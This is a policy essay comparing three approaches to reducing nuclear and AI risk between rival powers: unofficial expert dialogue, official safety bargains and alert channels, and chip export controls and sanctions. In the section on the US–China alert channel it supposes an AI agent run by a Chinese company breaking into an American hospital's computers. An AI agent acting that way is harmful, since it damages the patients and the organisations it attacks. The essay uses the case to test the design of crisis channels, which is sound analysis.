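Founders Pledge thinks drawing attention to an overlooked danger is the strongest of these, especially in a closed society. A foundation that wants to change American policy can fund think tanks and academics in Washington. In China the law may forbid similar grants, officials may suspect an influence operation, and the money might end up supporting sensitive technology. Dialogue is therefore "one of the only levers" that funders have in such countries. That is a good reason for a funder to look at dialogue first, but dialogue may still have little effect.

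The evidence differs between these mechanisms. The black boxes are an example of technical problem-solving. In the ABM case, Rani finds that the scientists came to trust one another but that this probably did not increase trust between officials, and finds no sign that the governments used Pugwash to exchange information about their missile-defence plans. More recently, Chinese delegates at an unofficial nuclear dialogue said that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. They gave up nothing by saying this, so the sceptics' argument about promises that are easy to make applies here, and Founders Pledge itself warns against taking the assurance at face value.

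Founders Pledge also cites Tobias Böhmelt's study of conflict mediation, one of the few attempts to measure the effect of unofficial talks. The study suggests that official mediation is about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompany it. This is weak evidence, because organisers may choose disputes that were easier to settle anyway.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how little contact can achieve. The United States renounced biological weapons under Nixon and joined the convention banning them, but Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who later defected, wrote that they felt sure American offensive work continued, even though their spies could not prove it. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge suggests that more exchanges between experts might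 have prevented this. Yet Pugwash had been meeting for about 15 years when the convention opened for signature in 1972, and Founders Pledge lists the convention among the agreements Pugwash may have influenced. If Pugwash did influence it, its scientists helped to bring about an agreement that the Soviet government signed but ignored.

### The warning of 2020

In a more recent case, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed in the summer of 2020 that an American attack in the South China Sea was imminent. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, reportedly phoned a Chinese counterpart, General Li, and promised to call ahead if the United States was going to attack.

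A former American policymaker who was working in the Defense Department at the time told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised their fear of an attack through track 2 and track 1.5 dialogues with American institutions. The message reached the department's leaders, who used an official telephone link to tell China that no attack was coming.

The claim that unofficial channels carried the warning rests on this one anonymous interview. The claim is plausible, because Chinese officials who feared an attack had good reason to use every channel they had. But American intelligence agencies might have noticed their alarm anyway, and then the call would have happened without the dialogues.

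If the account is right, this episode succeeded in a different way from the ABM Treaty. The Chinese side wanted to be heard, and the dialogues gave it a way to prompt an American reassurance. Nobody had to persuade Xi of a new theory or wait years for an idea to reach the leadership. Contact can plausibly work this way even when the two governments agree on very little, as long as the people involved already know each other.

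### From the Soviet Union to today's China and Russia

China's Communist Party modelled its state on the Soviet one, with a Politburo and a general secretary, and Xi has concentrated power further. By Evangelista's logic, an idea that won Xi over could have a large effect on policy. Founders Pledge accepts the parallel but calls its relevance today a major uncertainty. The doubt is mostly about the steps before the leader gives an order.

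Soviet scientists had unusual standing. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza wrote personally to Stalin, a rare privilege that Kojevnikov (2013), in *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity*, links to the extraordinary importance Soviet culture gave to science. The Chinese nuclear experts whom foreigners meet seem to be further from power, judging by the case of the missile silos. Expert contact may be more promising on AI, as Chinese specialists helped persuade their government to set up an AI safety association. However, a civilian body is a much smaller request than a limit on weapons.

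A delegation under tight political control can still build trust with foreign scientists. Beijing tightly controlled its early Pugwash participants, but Moscow did the same in the conferences' first years, and the Soviet delegates still gained the trust of Western scientists. They appeared loyal at home while showing their foreign colleagues that they wanted compromise.

The leader's aims probably matter more. Brezhnev already wanted an arms control agreement when the scientists' argument helped to produce one. Xi expects a larger arsenal to improve China's position, so a Chinese scientist arguing for nuclear limits is much less likely to persuade him. In 1996 Kubbig saw striking parallels between US–Chinese relations and US–Soviet relations in the early 1960s, and found some encouragement in then general secretary Jiang Zemin's reputation for supporting cooperation. That hope became outdated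 when the leadership changed. Another change could revive it, which is one argument for maintaining contacts when prospects look poor.

Foreign experts also have less to offer that is new. Pugwash mattered partly because Soviet scientists could hear the American case in person almost nowhere else, whereas Chinese AI researchers can read foreign safety research online. On military matters, secrecy still makes outside information valuable, as it did for the Soviet moderates.

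Frequent meetings helped to change minds in the 1960s, but US–China meetings on nuclear weapons have been scarce. In *AMA*, a discussion with Lizka and Ruhl (2023), Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, said that only one unofficial US–China dialogue focused on strategic nuclear issues. At the meetings that do take place, Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more candidly at the bar afterwards. One of Founders Pledge's interviewees described some dialogues as "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. As in the Soviet case, such people might carry a message upwards quickly, but they also give other participants a reason to avoid saying anything risky.

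The Soviet case is an imperfect guide to today's Russia too, even though Russia inherited Soviet weapons and institutions. Evangelista's work on the first post-Soviet years describes a state that was open to foreigners but too weak to carry out their recommendations. Vladimir Putin has since rebuilt central control, so a decision to reduce nuclear risk would again be easier to enforce. That helps outsiders only if someone Putin trusts is willing to propose a foreign idea, and the war in Ukraine has made doing so more dangerous.

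Some people who run unofficial networks are more hopeful. Nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Thomson and Ingram (2022) wrote in *Philanthropy and Nuclear Risk Reduction* that members of the European Leadership Network and its Asian sister organisation could get proposals to officials in the Kremlin. They were writing on behalf of the European network and seeking support from philanthropists, and they gave no example of a proposal that had changed a Russian decision.

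## The case for official bargains and shared safety help

No government wants a thief to steal one of its warheads or a missile crew to fire without orders. Supporters of official bargains and practical help start from dangers like these, where Moscow, Beijing and Washington already want the same outcome. They argue that outsiders should look for safety measures that a rival would welcome but has not managed to adopt, because trying to change what the rival wants is wasted effort.

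A government that already wants to be safer may need a partner's help because it lacks money or know-how. It may also hold back because it doubts that its rival will take the same precautions. Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to delay a powerful AI model for extra safety tests. If both wait, each gains 3 points. A government that waits alone gains nothing, and one that doesn't wait gains 2 whatever the other does. Waiting is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival also waits is above two-thirds, because 3 × ⅔ = 2. An agreement that raised each side's estimate of that chance from 60% to 70% would change both decisions without changing either government's aims.

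The result depends on the payoffs. If a government gained 4 points instead of 2 by releasing its model while the other waited, releasing would be the better choice whatever its rival did, and reassurance would achieve nothing. So the case for bargains is strongest where neither side gains much by cheating, which is truer of preventing unauthorised nuclear use than of slowing down an AI race.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

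In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming until its crew enters a code held by higher authorities. A rogue officer who seized a locked weapon could not easily set it off. American officials also had reason to want such locks on Soviet weapons, since a rogue Soviet officer could also start a nuclear war between the two countries.

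Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, examines when Washington has shared such methods in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Washington let the Soviet Union learn the basic idea behind the locks, for example when the Pentagon official John McNaughton described them in a public speech in December 1962. After the Cold War, American and Russian specialists worked together on much more sensitive questions of warhead safety. But when China asked for help with the locks in the 1990s, Washington refused.

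Rivalry alone cannot explain this pattern. McNaughton spoke two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet Union was a far more dangerous opponent than China was in the 1990s. Ding attributes the pattern to some safety technology being much harder to share. A competent engineer who hears that an early coded lock is possible can design one. Later locks sit deep inside a weapon so that a thief cannot simply cut them out, and fitting one requires detailed knowledge of how that weapon works.

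Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing the work and find it hard to write down. Engineers pass it on by working side by side, and in doing so the helping country may reveal features of its own warheads, while the recipient may show a rival how to disable its weapons. Both countries therefore need a good deal of trust before they start.

American and Russian weapons scientists had time to build a working relationship. The heads of their nuclear laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992, and in 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on exchanging information about warhead safety and security. Laboratory contacts with China began in the mid-1990s but collapsed by the end of the decade, amid American allegations that China had stolen warhead designs.

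Ding's theory fits these cases well, but there are few of them, and other explanations fit too. Relations with China were still strained by the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and American officials had legal worries about helping another country with its weapons. It is also hard to tell how much difference the early hints to Moscow made, because Soviet leaders had their own strong reasons to keep control of their weapons and might have developed locks without the hints.

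The same distinction applies to testing AI models. An American laboratory can easily send China a list of test questions. The skill of finding a model's hidden abilities is harder to pass on, and sharing it might require engineers from both countries to work together on systems that neither country wants the other to see. By Ding's reasoning, the two countries should start with methods they can write down, and build working relationships before they need to share anything more difficult.

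### What Nunn-Lugar achieved

The largest programme of practical help began as the Soviet Union was falling apart in 1991. Its nuclear weapons were spread across several republics, and the government guarding them was running out of money. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and dismantling the weapons. The programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, ran in Russia for more than twenty years.

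The Pentagon mostly supplied equipment and services instead of cash. It paid contractors to cut up missiles and submarines, and it provided secure railcars for moving warheads and fences for storage sites. By 2013 the American government's tally for the former Soviet Union included:

- more than 7,600 strategic warheads taken out of service
- about 900 land-based intercontinental missiles destroyed
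- more than 680 submarine-launched missiles destroyed
- 33 missile submarines destroyed
- 155 bombers destroyed

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996, although security assurances and diplomatic pressure also played a part.

These totals overstate the programme's effect. Moscow had signed an arms reduction treaty in 1991 that required deep cuts, and many of the missiles were ageing, so Russia would have scrapped some of them anyway. A warhead taken out of service has also not necessarily been destroyed, and Russia dismantled warheads in its own closed plants, without American observers.

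Moscow accepted the help because it could not easily afford the arms cuts it had promised. It also wanted the weapons in neighbouring republics returned to Russia, and its generals feared theft as much as the Americans did. Being able to take the equipment while keeping foreigners out of its most sensitive buildings also made the help easier to accept.

Even willing partners could waste a lot of money. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a Siberian plant to destroy rocket fuel from scrapped missiles. In 2002 Russia disclosed that it had already used the fuel for space launches, so the plant had no fuel to destroy.

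By 2012 Russia could pay for much of the work itself. It disliked giving Americans access to military sites, and it objected to terms that shielded American contractors from liability for accidents. That October it announced it would not renew the agreement, which expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement kept some nuclear security work going, but relations broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. That December, Russian officials told the Americans that Russia would end most of the remaining joint work on securing nuclear material in the country.

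Russia still shared the aim of preventing theft of its nuclear material, but it no longer needed the help enough to put up with the foreigners who came with it. This makes Nunn-Lugar a poor model for China, which can pay for its own safety measures. Outsiders might still offer Beijing know-how, or a promise to take the same precautions themselves.

### From Geneva to Lima

Official US–China talks on AI mostly offer the second of these. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold them, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two governments issued no joint statement, and their separate accounts differed. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and they called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology.

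Six months later, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi called for care in developing military AI and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up nothing by affirming this, because its 2022 nuclear policy review had already promised to keep a human involved in such decisions. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. The United States therefore got something it had asked for, although who deserves the credit is disputed.

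The statement did not provide for inspections or set a timetable. It did not lead to a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

### The summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent promised a protocol of best practices against misuse by non-state actors and said Beijing wanted to discuss safeguards because America led in AI (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Chinese state media and commentators later said Washington had called for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times 2026).

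Each side could thus present the talks at home as a sign of its own strength. That probably made them easier to start, but it is little guide to what either government would do for safety. Washington also had another motive for taking part. Former officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the talks give the United States valuable insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore has good reason to say little during the talks.

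The May summit also committed both countries to a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase that had already caused confusion in the nuclear talks. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The American wording then moved closer to China's. The White House's account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". The September version added "respect", which is much of what Chinese leaders mean by stability. Washington may have been offering political recognition in return for practical cooperation, but one added word is weak evidence of that.

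On September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents that threatened national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Placing AI safety under trade talks brings it to senior officials, but those officials do not test models or command missile forces, which is another instance of the expertise-authority gap.

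Trump and Xi approved both the dialogue and the channel in Washington a few days later. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It said both countries would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI". China's release, summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), confirmed the dialogue and the channel but still called the technology AI.

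China also said in its release that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum may matter more for nuclear risk than the AI channel, because it would directly involve the armed forces.

The governments disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Two days after the fact sheet appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing would keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva in 2024.

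### What Shenzhen added

On 10 November, before the third summit of the year, Bessent said the United States expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The American plan showed no sign of a commitment to delay a model that failed testing.

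Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of this commitment, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only a "major military operation". The first is much broader, because armies make many small decisions with software every minute.

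China's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's view of what they should do and mentions no military agreement. If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen agreement went well beyond the Lima one, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the evidence for the Lima agreement is better, because both governments reported the same commitment.

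| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Regular exchange on risks and benefits | The same, under the name AI | Who takes part, and what happens to its conclusions |
| Model testing | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Not mentioned in Xinhua's reports of the September and November summits | Which tests, and whether either side shares results |
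| Alert channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September, not mentioned in Xinhua's Shenzhen report | Thresholds, staffing and duties after an alert |
| Human control | A person must take part in major military operations | AI should always remain under human control | What the person must do |

The gaps in the alert channel are the most serious. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

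Suppose an AI agent run by a Chinese company breaks into an American hospital's computers. The company may not know whether to tell a ministry, and the ministry may not know whether one hospital counts as a national security threat. If someone in Beijing sends a warning, the Americans may ask for the agent's activity logs, which the company regards as trade secrets. The public information about the channel doesn't resolve these questions.

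Neither Bessent's reported remarks after Shenzhen nor Xinhua's account says that the channel is working or that engineers have exchanged any test methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. New American limits on China's access to AI chips, announced in the week of the Shenzhen summit, could make progress harder, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) name them among the threats to the thaw.

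Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also discussed nuclear weapons at a three-way summit in 2026. Ng's newspaper reported that the summit ended with calls for fewer of these weapons, which is far short of a bargain.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Critics can object that deals like these only write down what each government had already decided to do. The objection fits the Lima statement well, at least on the American side, and much of the 2026 diplomacy, in which neither government has publicly accepted a limit on the models it may build or release. It applies less to Nunn-Lugar, because Russia wanted to secure its weapons but was short of money, so foreign help could change how quickly and safely it did the work.

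The main reply is that an agreement that changes nothing in normal times may still help in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate, and Moscow passed the message on to Egypt. Nobody can prove that the Soviet side would otherwise have misread the flights, but incident channels exist to reduce that risk.

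Chinese and American leaders have not always used the channels they had. The telephone call during the war scare of 2020 got through, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who sees the new emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders. That would be useful, since the refusal in 2023 was a political decision.

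A channel can also do harm if it works badly. Suppose an AI system in China starts attacking American power stations, and Washington thinks accident and deliberate attack equally likely. There is an 80% chance that Beijing will send a warning if it was an accident, and a 40% chance that it will send a false one to avoid blame if it was deliberate. A warning raises Washington's estimate of the chance that it was an accident from 50% to 67%, because 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. Silence lowers it to 25%, because 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. If Washington relies on these figures and the Chinese office is closed for the night, an accident will look more deliberate than it would with no channel.

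The content of a warning, like staffing and thresholds, helps determine whether the channel makes a crisis safer. Beijing could make a warning more believable by including details that American engineers could check at once, such as the addresses of the servers involved or a way to block the system. A government that had launched the attack on purpose would be much less willing to supply them.

The two countries could test much of this before a crisis without revealing anything about their models. Operators on the US–Soviet hotline sent each other test messages around the clock to make sure the line worked and someone was there to read them.

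## The case for pressure and technology denial

Alert channels and shared safety tests work only if Beijing or Moscow wants them to. Supporters of denial are concerned with a government that has heard the arguments, turned down the bargain and means to build the technology anyway. Outsiders may still be able to limit what that government can build, because it needs chips, machine tools and navigation receivers, and companies in the United States and allied countries make most of the best ones.

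The case for technology denial includes two claims that people often merge. The first is that denial slows the development of a capability. The second, which is much harder to show, is that slowing it makes a catastrophe less likely.

### How the chip controls work

An export control bars companies from sending listed goods to certain buyers without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's best processors, therefore cannot lawfully make similar ones for Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the real target is advanced AI, which needs huge numbers of chips. It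 estimates that about 25,000 were used to train GPT-4.

The rules have loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. One condition, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), caps shipments to China at half of equivalent shipments to American users. The cap could still let China buy a lot of computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, rates the H200 as far better for training AI than any other chip available in China.

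Other controls cover the machines that make chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how Washington added more types of equipment in October 2023 and refined the limits on Americans supporting advanced Chinese chip factories. Those limits matter because the machines need constant maintenance. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and China has never received one.

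Until recently a Chinese company could avoid most of this by renting chips instead of buying them. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they needed a licence to supply chips to a Chinese-headquartered company wherever it operated. But such a company could generally rent time on someone else's chips, for example in a Malaysian data centre. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route.

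The new rule uses a measure called total processing performance. For one chip, it is roughly the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 manages about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The rule's threshold is 12,000,000, which equals about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s by the count in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provisions:

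- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide more than the threshold to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer across several linked buildings.
- The rule also covers later changes of use. An operator that bought chips for other customers and then rents them to a Chinese company may need a licence.
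- Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned operators.

A limit of 750 chips allows ordinary business use and small experiments but not training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands. The weak point is probably the word "know", since a Chinese customer can hide its identity by using a company registered elsewhere.

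### How much computing China has

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power on paper, Huawei's output is 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

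The controls seem to explain much of this. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC because it can't buy the best chip-printing machines. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so Huawei clearly wanted foreign parts when it could get them. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

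China's disadvantage comes only partly from US policy. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also attributes it to Chinese chip software, which is unstable and poorly documented. By 2025, only two notable models developed entirely in China had used Chinese chips for training, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

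Chinese companies have therefore kept using Nvidia's chips, and have smuggled many of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the amount each might sell.

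The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Assuming 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived, the total is about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Trade records offer a rough independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

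Smuggling weakens the controls but does not make them useless. About 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, by Epoch AI's count of chip imports and domestic production.

However, these figures count chips by where they are, not by who uses them. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of computing abroad. The lower figure would roughly match everything they have smuggled. The upper one would eliminate most of the sevenfold gap between the two countries. It is the most they could reach, so the true amount is probably far lower, but no official figure exists.

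### A large gap in chips, a small one in models

China's best AI models trail America's by much less than its chips do. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. Other tests have found a smaller gap. On Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind the best American one in March, according to Stanford's AI Index, summarised in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for text on Arena and cost 40% less.

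Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks when British and American government testers evaluated it (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). This result is more relevant to catastrophic risk than Arena scores, which measure what users like rather than dangerous ability.

A country with a seventh of the computing can be only months behind because methods improve, which steadily reduces the computing needed to reach a given level. If that requirement fell tenfold a year (an invented but not absurd figure), a lab with a seventh of the leader's computing could match the leader's current model in about ten months, because ten months of progress would cut the requirement about sevenfold. Halving that lab's computing again would add only three or four months to its delay. The real relationship is messier, but this calculation shows why a drastic shortage of chips may cause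 only a modest delay.

Low headline costs can also mislead. DeepSeek's V3 paper reported 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, and many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst, pointed out in testimony to Congress in 2025 that the total covered only the final successful run and left out the hundreds of experiments before it.

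Distillation shrinks the gap further. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. American companies can fight this by closing suspicious accounts or hiding their models' reasoning. These safeguards are also a form of technology denial, though private companies carry them out.

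US chip curbs and the crackdown on distillation seem to be having some effect. Z.ai, a Beijing company, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 and missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the best-known estimate of the effect of losing computing, which appears in the same report, people familiar with Moonshot said the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its successor would arrive in mid-2027 or later instead of around January.

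This forecast comes from a company, was passed on anonymously, and assumes a complete cut-off. The November rule allows licences and small rentals, and its deadline for existing services hasn't arrived, so release dates can't yet show its effect. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size. Chinese engineers may be learning to need fewer chips because chips are scarce.

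### Western parts in Russian missiles

Sanctions on Russia target the parts inside weapons. A cruise missile needs processors, memory and satellite navigation receivers, but Russian factories make mostly older types of chip. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them American. Drones also depend on foreign components. CNN reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian investigators had taken 52 parts out of a downed Iranian-made Shahed, the model for Russia's own long-range attack drone, and traced 40 to American companies.

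After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments banned direct sales of parts used in Russian weapons. They agreed on a list of about 50 categories of goods that matter most to those weapons, and they penalise traders who pass them on to Russia. But navigation chips are small and cheap, and the same chips are used in millions of ordinary products. A distributor may sell a box of them to a trader in Hong Kong without knowing that the next buyer is in Moscow. So in December 2023 the United States also threatened to penalise foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, and some Chinese banks began refusing Russian business.

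The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia still spent only about 10% less on imports of the most important battlefield goods than it had before the sanctions. But prices had risen. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for everyone else. Some of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive products. But if average prices had risen by half by 2023, a 10% fall in spending would mean about 40% fewer goods (0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6).

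Russian missile output rose despite sanctions. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute estimated that Russia produced 56 Kh-101 cruise missiles in 2021 and 420 in 2023. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence, which has a stake in the subject but also follows it closely, estimated that Russia was building about 2,700 Shahed-type drones a month. These numbers might have been higher still without sanctions, but nobody has a good estimate of how much higher.

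Higher prices for electronics did little to limit Russian missile production because they add little to the cost of a missile. If electronics make up $20,000 of a million-dollar missile, doubling their price adds 2% to the total, and a government at war will pay that. A state can also move scarce parts from cars and washing machines to weapons. An AI company that needs 50,000 of the newest processors can't take them from other goods in this way, which is probably why denial has worked better against Chinese AI than against Russian missiles.

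### How a slower rival might make the world safer

Supporters' favourite argument is that if Chinese labs are far behind, American labs can stop to test a dangerous model without losing the race. But the American labs have to choose to stop, and Trump's reluctance to add safeguards suggests that Washington would rather keep its lead than give up part of it for testing.

Whether denial makes the world safer can depend on how likely a lab is to use the extra time for safety, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose denial lengthens the American lead by six months, and a lab that used the time for safety would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from 3% to 2%. If there is a 30% chance that the lab would use the time that way, denial lowers the expected risk by 0.3 percentage points. If anger over the controls also raises the chance of a catastrophic war by 0.4 points, denial makes the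 world more dangerous overall. If the chance that the lab would use the time for safety were 50%, the reduction would be 0.5 points, and denial would make the world safer.

Denial might also leave fewer labs at the frontier. If ten labs each had an independent 1% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 9.6%. With five labs it would be 4.9%. But chip controls only delay a lab's arrival at the frontier, and the lab will be just as dangerous when it gets there unless someone has learned to handle the danger in the meantime.

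The argument is more convincing for models that anyone can download, because a company can't recall such a model once it has published it. If an American model becomes able to find serious flaws in software and a downloadable Chinese one matches it eight months later, defenders have eight months to repair the flaws. Another six months would help them whether or not any American lab slowed down. But denial may also have led to more of these models. DW (2026) reports that Chinese companies facing the chip curbs put their effort into open models built on "good enough" technology.

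Finally, supporters claim that the controls give Washington bargaining power. If America's lead made Beijing willing to discuss AI safeguards, as Bessent says, the controls may have contributed to that willingness. But they are useful in a bargain only if Washington might lift them, and lifting them would stop them from holding back Chinese AI. The American proposal for an AI alert channel left out chip controls, so for now the government seems to be choosing to keep the controls rather than trade them for concessions.

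### How denial might backfire

One objection to restricting chips is that a lab short of them will cut safety work first. Supporters can answer that testing a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and that a lab with plenty of chips might use them all to make its models more capable. There is little evidence either way. Weak safeguards in some Chinese models could come from a shortage of chips, competition or indifference. Blocking distillation is easier to defend on safety grounds, because a developer can copy a model's useful answers without copying its refusals.

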